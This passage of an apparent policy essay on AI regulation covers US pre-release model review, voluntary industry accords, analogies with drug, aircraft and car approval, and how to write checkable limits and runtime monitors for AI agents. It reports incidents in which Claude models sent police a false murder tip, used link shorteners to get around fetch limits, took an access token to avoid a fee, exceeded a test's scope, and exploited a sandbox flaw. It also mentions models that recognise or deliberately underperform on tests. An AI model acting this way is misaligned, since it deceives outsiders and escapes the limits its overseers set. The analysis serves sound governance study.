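The order's benchmark determines which models are covered, but the order does not say how to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, what happens if officials object to what they find, or how updated versions are treated. Under Section 3, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the review as voluntary. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order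 but wanted to go further. Roll Call (2026) reported that his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would make reporting and monitoring mandatory and set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

### From the June order to the December deadlines

Within weeks, the government had affected the release of models from two companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the fullest account. It says that on 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Export controls restrict supply to foreigners, and US rules generally treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An online service cannot easily sort its customers by nationality, which may explain why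 the controls cut off Americans too.

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limited launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned an open one. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The executive order had given agencies until 1 August to build the benchmark, so both interventions came before the deadline for the process meant to identify covered models.

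The administration finished its voluntary framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had read the rules, but the preview mostly left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right called for the administration to publish the framework.

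Trump signed two documents on 29 September, and neither turned the framework into a licensing law. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the government now prefers "super intelligence".

The other was an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the accord, it may also make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"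 crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord covers company conduct, and a signatory can comply fully and still release a model without anyone's permission. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House task force that oversees AI policy. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs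 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

More rules could follow. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight after the November midterm elections. The law firm advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

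### Voluntary in name

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. It says developers cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in the title of its client alert.

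The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI said it had changed its plans at the government's request, and the broad release came after officials approved it. The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is weaker because it rests on the order of events. A company might delay a launch for two weeks because officials had raised a point worth checking. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its article and Conner's have the same author, so they are not independent judgements.

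Still, after the events of June, a large developer would be rash to treat the review as optional. In some ways the review is worse for the developer than a licence requirement. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a drug, the company gets written reasons and can go to court. By contrast, the executive order, by its own terms, creates no right enforceable against the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind Commerce's export powers, exempts decisions under it from the usual law for challenging agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. By disclaiming a licensing system, the administration also avoided writing down the procedures that a licensing statute would normally contain.

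The think tank wants the government to keep the power to stop a model, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, for temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The case for checking first

Some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can take back the instructions for a pathogen once a model has given them out, just as nobody can take back downloaded weights, and the damage may exceed everything the developer could pay. If a legislator thinks such cases are realistic, the law has to act before the model is released to be useful.

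Evidence is also easiest to get before release. The developer has the model, the test results and the engineers who built it, and it wants approval, so it has good reason to answer questions quickly. Once the product is on sale, each answer may end up in a lawsuit, and the developer gains by answering slowly. Approval also requires the developer, which knows the most about the product, to prove that the product is safe.

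A delay can be useful even if the authority never refuses a release. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If banks, hospitals and utilities get to use it a month before criminals do, they can find and repair many of those flaws in that time. This is the theory behind the order's "trusted partners", and it works even if officials can't judge whether the model is safe. If the rule applied to every leading developer, no company would fall behind the others by waiting.

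Reviewing a model before release is worthwhile if p × q × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster, q is the chance that the review would prevent it, H is the cost of the disaster, and D is the cost of delaying the model. If one model in a hundred would cause a disaster, review prevents half of these disasters, and each delay costs $200 million, then H has to exceed $40 billion. The cost of an engineered pandemic would easily exceed that, but the cost of bad tax advice from a chatbot would not. H should include only harm that correcting the model after release could not prevent. The value of q depends on how well tests predict behaviour, which is uncertain for models that can recognise a test.

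In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation under which oversight of frontier laboratories would start earlier than a release check. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

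Under Amodei's blocking power, training goes ahead unless officials object, whereas under an approval rule the developer has to wait for permission. Blocking therefore causes less delay when the agency is slow or short of staff, but it also lets more training runs through. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could certainly bear the burden of such rules more easily than a newcomer. That is a reason to limit the rules to the few largest developers, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

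### What a check at release misses

A model often changes after the authority reviews it. Developers retrain it, change its standing instructions and adjust its safeguards, often within weeks, and customers make changes of their own. Suppose the government approved the closed model behind one of the firm's two invoice agents in March, and the firm connected that agent to its bank account in April. The agent could then move money, even though the model's weights had not changed. The firm could go further with the open-weight model and retrain it on its own invoices, and no approving authority would hear about it.

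If every change needed a new approval, developers would put off repairs as well as risky additions. US medical device law offers a compromise. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes with their original application, setting out what they will alter and how they will test the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking another approval. This works for software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, because the plan can state an error rate that each new version must meet, but a general-purpose model has no single such error rate.

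The original approval has the same difficulty, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general model. The approval therefore has to be either very broad or confined to particular dangers. The review under the executive order covers only cyber capabilities. This makes it feasible, but a model that has been through it may still be good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The public might easily think "reviewed by the government" means more than it does.

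Much of the risk may also arise before any release. Developers use their newest models internally for months to write code and do research, and an unreleased model with broad access to the company's computers could leak data or damage the training of its successor. A thief could also steal the weights. An approval rule tied to release does not address these risks and may increase them, because a developer that expects a long review has a reason to make fuller use of the model in-house. Under the executive order, a developer may consult the government during development, but the 30-day window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it never applies to a model that stays inside the company.

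Conduct rules can cover a developer's internal use of a model even if it never releases the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address the same risk. Anthropic is experimenting with a weaker version, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Outsiders would find either wait harder to check than a public launch, because they would need to see who inside the company was using the model and for what.

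### Secrecy, politics and speech

The government has good reasons to classify the questions in a cyber benchmark. Publishing them would show attackers what it worries about, and developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. These reasons apply only to the questions, so the government could still publish who must submit models, how long the review may take, what kinds of finding lead to a restriction and how to appeal. US officials had published none of this by mid-October, which gave companies that had seen the framework an advantage over those that had not.

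Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but rejects its Democratic counterpart, or that holds back one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the worry about retaliation has more evidence behind it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military use of its models. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another under a different law. An approval power would give officials another way to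 punish a company they dislike, and without a published standard the motive would be harder to prove in court.

Requiring a licence to publish weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) concerned export rules that required a mathematician to get a licence before posting the source code of an encryption program. A three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that the code was expression and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the opinion never became binding. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First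 Amendment protects source code. Commerce again used export controls on software in June 2026, so the parallel is close.

It is harder to argue that model weights are protected speech than that source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights for their meaning. Courts have also allowed limits on what code does, as opposed to what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A narrow security test for models that companies offer as a paid service would probably be easier to defend in court than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing weights.

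The procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing authority to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and allow a prompt judicial ruling. A secret framework without an appeal provides none of these safeguards. A statute with a short deadline and access to a judge would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge, and would also address part of the complaint about politics.

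### Medicines, aircraft and cars

People on both sides of the debate cite the regulation of older industries. The four regimes most relevant here differ in who decides whether a product can be sold and in what the maker must do when the product changes.

| Product | Before sale | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The FDA approves each drug for stated uses | The maker needs prior approval for major changes and reports minor ones |
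| US airliners | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, with much checking by the maker's own staff | The FAA certifies significant changes to the design |
| US cars (safety) | The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards | The maker certifies again |
| European cars | A national authority approves each type | The maker returns to the authority if the change affects what it approved |

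Drug regulation shows that requiring approval before sale can produce new evidence. Until 1962, US companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. After Congress added the second requirement, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products already on sale and found about a third of them ineffective. The companies had sold these for years without discovering this, or without disclosing it. AI developers might similarly learn more about their models if they had to provide evidence about them before selling them.

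The comparison with drugs fails because a pill has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, and a trial with several thousand patients can measure the outcome that matters. No ethical trial could measure how often a model helps someone commit mass murder. Approval is not enough even for pills. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors may also prescribe a drug for illnesses it was not approved to treat, often with weaker evidence, and almost every use of a general model resembles this practice.

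The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail when a product changes and the regulator depends on the applicant. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. It first intended the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what airline pilots needed to learn. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

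An AI authority would depend on developers at least as much as the FAA depends on Boeing, because developers have more specialists and far more computing power than any agency. But the 737 MAX case is poor evidence against requiring approval in general. US passenger airlines, flying aircraft that the FAA had certified, went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the plane might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix and grounded it only after the second crash, although it already had the evidence and the power to do so.

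Cars offer the closest comparison between the two approaches, because similar vehicles are sold under both. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and starts selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, tests some of them and can order recalls. In the EU, a recognised laboratory tests each type of car, and a national authority must approve it before it goes on sale. That approval is valid throughout the EU. The US road death rate is more than twice the EU's, but Americans drive further, in heavier vehicles and on different roads, so the difference doesn't show which approach makes safer cars.

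Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows that approval before sale can miss deliberate cheating. The company wrote software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only then. Neither European type approval nor American certification caught it. American authorities certify emissions before sale, even though they let makers certify safety themselves. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. In response, the EU kept type approval and added checks on cars already in use, with fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

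American self-certification works, to the extent that it does, because the standards are precise. A federal standard specifies how to run a crash test and what forces the dummy may register, so an official can take a car from a showroom, repeat the manufacturer's test and get a comparable result. The firm's rule that an invoice agent may not pay more than $5,000 without sign-off is precise enough to be certified and checked in the same way. "Does not create unreasonable risk" is too vague for that, and a developer that certified its own model against those words would be promising very little.

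## Writing a bound that can be checked

A law on payments could set a $5,000 limit for AI agents, or it could tell firms to take reasonable care with them. The form of a duty determines how much its author must know in advance and what evidence is needed to prove a breach.

### Forms of duty

A law can ban an action, such as paying anyone who is not an approved supplier. Whoever writes the law has to foresee the action and describe it well enough for others to recognise it. A numerical limit, such as a $5,000 cap on payments, is just as easy to check, but somebody has to choose the number, and a payment of $5,001 is hardly more dangerous than one of $5,000.

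A law can also ban an outcome, such as money reaching a fraudster, however it happens, so its drafters don't need to foresee the method. But an investigator has to show that the agent caused the outcome, and a careful firm can breach the rule through bad luck. For example, a criminal who takes over a supplier's email account and sends new bank details might fool an experienced clerk as easily as an agent.

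A standard such as reasonable care covers mistakes that nobody foresaw, but a firm may not learn whether its precautions were reasonable until a court rules on them.

The remaining form, management-based regulation, requires a firm to identify its own risks, write and follow procedures to reduce them, check the results and revise the procedures. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that most AI regulation should take this form. They compare fixed rules to guardrails and management duties to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but needs someone to hold it. A fixed rule requires the regulator to know the right actions and results beforehand, but developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and the uses of AI are too varied and change too fast for one set of rules.

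The evidence for management duties comes from other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found toxic air pollution was lower in US states that required pollution-prevention plans, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to plan their safety controls. Researchers could measure both effects because somebody already counted emissions and illnesses. Nobody has a comparable yearly count for rare AI catastrophes, so a developer's plan could be poor for years before anyone noticed.

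One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how a leash can fail. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but did not identify her as a person or predict whether she would cross the car's path. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. Perhaps it would have, but the company already had a human overseeing the system, and that did not prevent the death.

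A firm can also follow a bad plan faithfully. An inspector who confirms that it assessed its risks and held its meetings still doesn't know whether its agent behaved well. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. The firm with the invoice agents needs both kinds of duty, because it uses its risk process to set sensible limits, which then give it something definite to check.

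### The invoice limits as conditions on a log

The firm's three limits become checkable once it writes them as conditions on a log, a list of events in the order they happened. Suppose the software around each agent records every invoice, approval, payment and message. Leaving aside whether outsiders can trust that record, a log passes if all three conditions hold at every step:

1. If the agent pays a supplier, that supplier is on the approved list at that moment.
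2. If the agent pays more than $5,000, an employee has already approved that amount for that supplier and that invoice.
3. If the agent sends data anywhere, the destination is on the firm's list of permitted destinations.

Writing out the conditions forces the firm to settle points the original wording left open. The words "at that moment" mean that removing a supplier from the list in June doesn't turn a payment made in May into a breach. The list of destinations has to include the firm's bank, or every payment instruction would break the third limit.

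Here are two logs from the same morning. Both suppliers are on the approved list.

| Step | Log that passes | Log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice 118 from Harlow Paper, $3,200 | Agent reads invoice 118 from Harlow Paper, $3,200 |
| 2 | Agent pays Harlow Paper $3,200 | Agent pays Harlow Paper $3,200 |
| 3 | Agent reads invoice 119 from Birch Freight, $7,400 | Agent reads invoice 119 from Birch Freight, $7,400 |
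| 4 | Agent asks a manager to approve invoice 119 | Agent asks a manager to approve invoice 119 |
| 5 | Manager approves $7,400 for invoice 119 | Agent pays Birch Freight $7,400 |
| 6 | Agent pays Birch Freight $7,400 | Manager approves $7,400 for invoice 119 |

The two logs contain the same six events, and by lunchtime both suppliers have been paid the correct amount. The second log fails at step 5 because the agent paid before the manager approved, and the approval at step 6 does not undo that failure.

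The conditions still let an agent pay Birch Freight in two instalments of $3,700 without approval for either. The firm could apply the limit to the total it pays on each invoice, but a dishonest supplier could then send two invoices. A weekly limit for each supplier would stop that, but it would also delay payments to honest suppliers who deliver often.

### What a monitor can enforce

The firm could check its logs at the end of each month, or it could run a monitor that examines each action just before the agent takes it and halts the agent if the action would break a limit. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules this kind of monitor can enforce. The monitor's decisions can depend only on the agent's steps so far, not on what the agent will do later or might have done in other circumstances.

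A rule therefore has to meet three requirements. It must judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it to other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put things right. And every breach must show up after a finite number of steps. If OK(r) means that run r is acceptable, the last two requirements are:

- if OK(t) is false for a finite run t, OK is false for every run that begins with t;
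- if OK(r) is false, OK is already false for the first i steps of r, for some number i.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. A monitor that enforces this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and then halts the program at any attempt to send a message.

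All three invoice limits are safety properties. The monitor has to store a little more data (the two lists and the approvals so far), but it can check each action as it comes. The firm can also write a separate monitor for each limit and run them together, since an action goes ahead only if every monitor permits it.

"Pay every valid invoice" is different because no log can show that an agent has broken it. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it tomorrow. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

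A deadline lets an auditor detect a breach, but it doesn't let a monitor prevent one by halting the agent. If an invoice must be paid within 30 days, the log will show on day 31 whether it was paid late, but the days keep passing even when the agent is halted. Basin et al. (2012) therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. They also mention more powerful monitors that can insert actions, and one of those could pay the invoice on day 29. A legislator who demands "technical controls" for every duty should know that some duties can only be checked afterwards.

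A rule against revealing secrets is even harder to check. Suppose the firm lets its agent write to suppliers but forbids it to reveal one supplier's prices to another. The agent reads a quote from Harlow Paper and then asks a rival to cut its price by 8%. Whether the 8% gives away Harlow's price depends on what the agent would have written if Harlow had quoted a different figure, and a single log doesn't record that. The firm can adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as no messages to suppliers after reading a competing supplier's quote. Schneider points out that a monitor that halted everything would enforce any safety property, but nobody would want it because it would stop acceptable actions too. The stricter rule has a milder form of this problem, since it also blocks harmless messages.

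Even a rule of the right kind works only if its terms cover every way of performing the action it restricts. A ban on sending data out has to cover email, web forms, shared folders and any other channel. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

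### Discrimination needs many cases

A log of one hiring decision rarely shows discrimination. Suppose an AI tool recommends 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants for interview, so the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule applies to the overall rates, so no single decision broke it. If the tool recommended each of the next 17 women, and no more men applied, the ratio would rise above 0.8. A monitor that halted the tool whenever the ratio fell below 0.8 might halt it after two applicants, if the tool recommended a man and then rejected a woman.

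A legislator who wants a checkable bound has to specify the groups, the statistic, the period and a minimum number of cases large enough to keep sampling error small. The bound then applies to all the decisions made in a period, such as a quarter, rather than to each decision.

A court may also ask whether an employer would have treated the same applicant differently if she had been a man. Like the question about Harlow's price, this compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An auditor can resubmit an application with only the sex changed, but other details may still reveal the applicant's original sex.

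Banning the use of sensitive information often fails to prevent discrimination, though it looks simpler and is easy to check. Coglianese and Crum observe that a model without racial data can still learn to discriminate by using variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes. The ban may even make discrimination worse, because developers need racial data to discover that their model treats groups differently.

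### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working on an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

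According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model's instructions banned it from logging in anywhere, opening an account, buying anything, giving out personal data or submitting anything "destructive". They did not ban submitting forms in general. The model kept to the first four bans. The fifth is a poor bound because people could disagree about whether a false murder tip is "destructive". Anthropic classed the case as submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have", a standard that was not on the list.

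Staying within bounds therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will do no harm. Somebody had written a reasonable list of dangerous actions on a website but had missed one. An agent can also break a limit without hurting anyone, as the invoice agent did when it paid Birch Freight before the manager approved.

Banning all forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from using the search box on many websites, since that is usually a form too. The firm with the invoice agents avoids this problem by listing what its agents may do and forbidding everything else. That works for a narrow job, but nobody can list in advance every acceptable action on a random web page. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since chosen a much blunter bound by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such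 behaviour.

The tip is also a good test of rules against deception, because the log proves only some of what such a rule might require. The statement was false, since the model had seen nobody, but its purpose is less clear. Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently just producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis may change this view. The police objected that the tip purported to come from a person who knew something about a homicide.

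Existing law takes both approaches to deception. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The tip closely fits that description, but a prosecutor has to prove what somebody knew, and no person at Anthropic knew about this tip when the model sent it. US consumer protection law can treat a company's claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, whatever the company intended. The second approach is much easier to check for agents. A bound could forbid an agent from presenting itself as a human witness, and an auditor could check its messages against that rule without deciding what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

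Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A precise bound makes old breaches easier to find because staff can search for a type of event, while a search for "anything destructive" needs judgement from the start. In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic described searching about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That simple test left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for a Claude model to examine more closely.

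Some of the other cases in the October report would look ordinary in a log that recorded too little. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital pass, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. To show the breach, a log would have to record where the token came from and whether the user had a right to it, as well as the request and its success. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and says they had minimal real-world impact.

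In an earlier incident with more serious effects, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. "Intended scope" describes what the testers had in mind. A checkable bound might let the model read any website but send commands only to the simulated network's addresses.

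### Texas's HB 1709 and the spread of rules

Hammond and Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that regulating use means watching everybody's use of everything. Their objection could also apply to conduct rules. A general-purpose system can hire, lend, diagnose and advise, so a legislature regulating its conduct may end up writing rules for all of these. Texas's HB 1709, introduced as the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, is an example of how broad such rules can become.

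The bill covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, anything on a list of 13 items, including employment, housing, insurance, health care, transportation, legal services and "constitutionally protected services or products". The bill exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but only if they were not themselves a substantial factor in such a decision, so the exemption did not apply in the cases where a firm would want to rely on it.

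Other wording made the bill narrower than this list suggests. It did not apply to small businesses. A system was a substantial factor only if it was considered in the decision, was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more heavily than any other factor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of an employer who advertises a job on social media could meet that test if the decision in question is who sees the advertisement. But the bill also defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, so it is unclear whether a job applicant counted. An employer would have had to pay a lawyer just to find out whether the law applied.

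The conduct that the bill prohibited was much narrower. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that state or federal law already forbade. Developers and deployers also had to use reasonable care against foreseeable risks of such discrimination and adopt a risk-management policy. Deployers had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. They also had to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system, even where this was obvious.

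So HB 1709 spread mainly because it required a management process for a long list of uses. A ban on discrimination also applies to everyone, but most firms do nothing special to comply, and an authority investigates only when it has a reason. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because a rule that requires firms to show that they stayed within bounds makes every covered firm keep records, including the great majority that never do anything wrong. The wider the rule's coverage, the lighter that burden has to be.

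General-purpose systems make a law's coverage harder to control. HB 1709 would not have covered the invoice agents, because paying a supplier is not a decision about a consumer. But if an employee then asked the same agent to rank tenants for a flat the firm owns, the bill could have applied, even though nobody had bought or changed any software. A useful first test, from Coglianese and Crum, is whether a human doing a similar task would warrant regulation. Firms already limit what a clerk may pay without a second signature, so a similar limit for an agent adds little. Few people would regulate a friend who recommends films, so the test gives little reason to regulate a system that does the same.

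Texas dropped most of this structure. In June 2025 it enacted a different bill, HB 149, which forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The new law covers far fewer firms. It is also harder to enforce, because the state needs evidence of intent and can no longer rely on outcome statistics alone.

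### Who should set the bounds

HB 1709 divided this work among nearly everyone who could do it. The legislature chose the prohibited conduct. Firms had to consider a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and guidance from the state's banking or insurance commissioner if that commissioner regulated them. The developer had to state how its system should and should not be used, and the deployer had to assess the system in its own setting.

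A legislature should decide that nobody may send the police false information, because that is a judgement about what people owe one another. It is less suited to setting a payment limit, which depends on the business and may need to change next year. A regulator can change a number faster and compare many firms, though it usually knows less about a firm's systems than the firm does. Coglianese and Crum suggest stricter duties for systems with a bad record, which could include requiring a regulator to approve the firm's management plan.

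Standards bodies can write the technical detail that statutes lack, such as what an agent's log must contain, but they can be slow. The European bodies preparing standards for the AI Act missed their original deadline in 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for proposing to postpone some of the Act's duties. Large companies can also take part in years of committee meetings more easily than small companies or the public can.

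The developer knows its model's weaknesses and can build in some bounds for every customer, such as requiring confirmation before a purchase. But the deployer, unlike the developer, knows that $5,000 is a sensible limit for this firm and which suppliers the firm trusts. It also has good reason to choose the limits carefully, since it would lose money on a bad purchase.

That incentive disappears when the harm falls on somebody else. A firm that sets its own bounds might guard its bank account but give little thought to the people its agent writes to. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no part in writing Claude's instructions. A legislature or regulator should therefore set the bounds that protect outsiders, while the deployer can set those that protect only itself. When a law lets the deployer choose a limit, it can still require the firm to record that limit before the agent starts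 work and to keep every earlier version, so that nobody can raise it after a bad payment.

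## What tests of conduct can establish

Before the firm gives an agent access to its bank account, it can test the agent on invented invoices and check each log against the three limits. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices and every log passes. The firm might then claim that nobody saw a breach, that the agent passed a test, that it will keep to the limits in real use, or that it cannot break them. People often infer one of these claims from another, but each needs different evidence.

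### Four claims about a clean record

The value of a report that no breach was seen depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incomplete search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came across transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, dating from January. A much wider search then found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

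To say that the agent passed a test, the firm has to state how many invoices the test used, where they came from and what counted as a failure. Others can then repeat or criticise the test, but the claim covers only those invoices.

A prediction that a system will comply in use is only as reliable as the tests behind it, which depends on how many trials were run and how closely the test invoices resemble those that suppliers and criminals will send.

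A single breach shows that the agent can break a limit, but no number of trials can show that it can't. Evidence for that has to come from how the firm builds the system around the model. If the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 without a code from a manager, the agent can't make one, whatever its model produces, unless it gets hold of the code. This reasoning fails if the barrier has a flaw that nobody knew about. Many developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can use only the files, programs and connections that the developer has allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it.

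### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent breaks a limit on any one invoice. If p is the same for every invoice and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest p that a clean run leaves open at the usual 95% standard, set that chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
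- for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Processing 10,000 invoices without a breach can't rule out a rate of 300 breaches per million payments. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a breach. At 20 seconds an invoice, that would take one agent almost two years, or 100 copies a week. This is practical for the firm because software checks the logs. If a person had to judge each run, as with medical advice, the same test would be impractical.

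A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact form of the formula to a simulated walking robot and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

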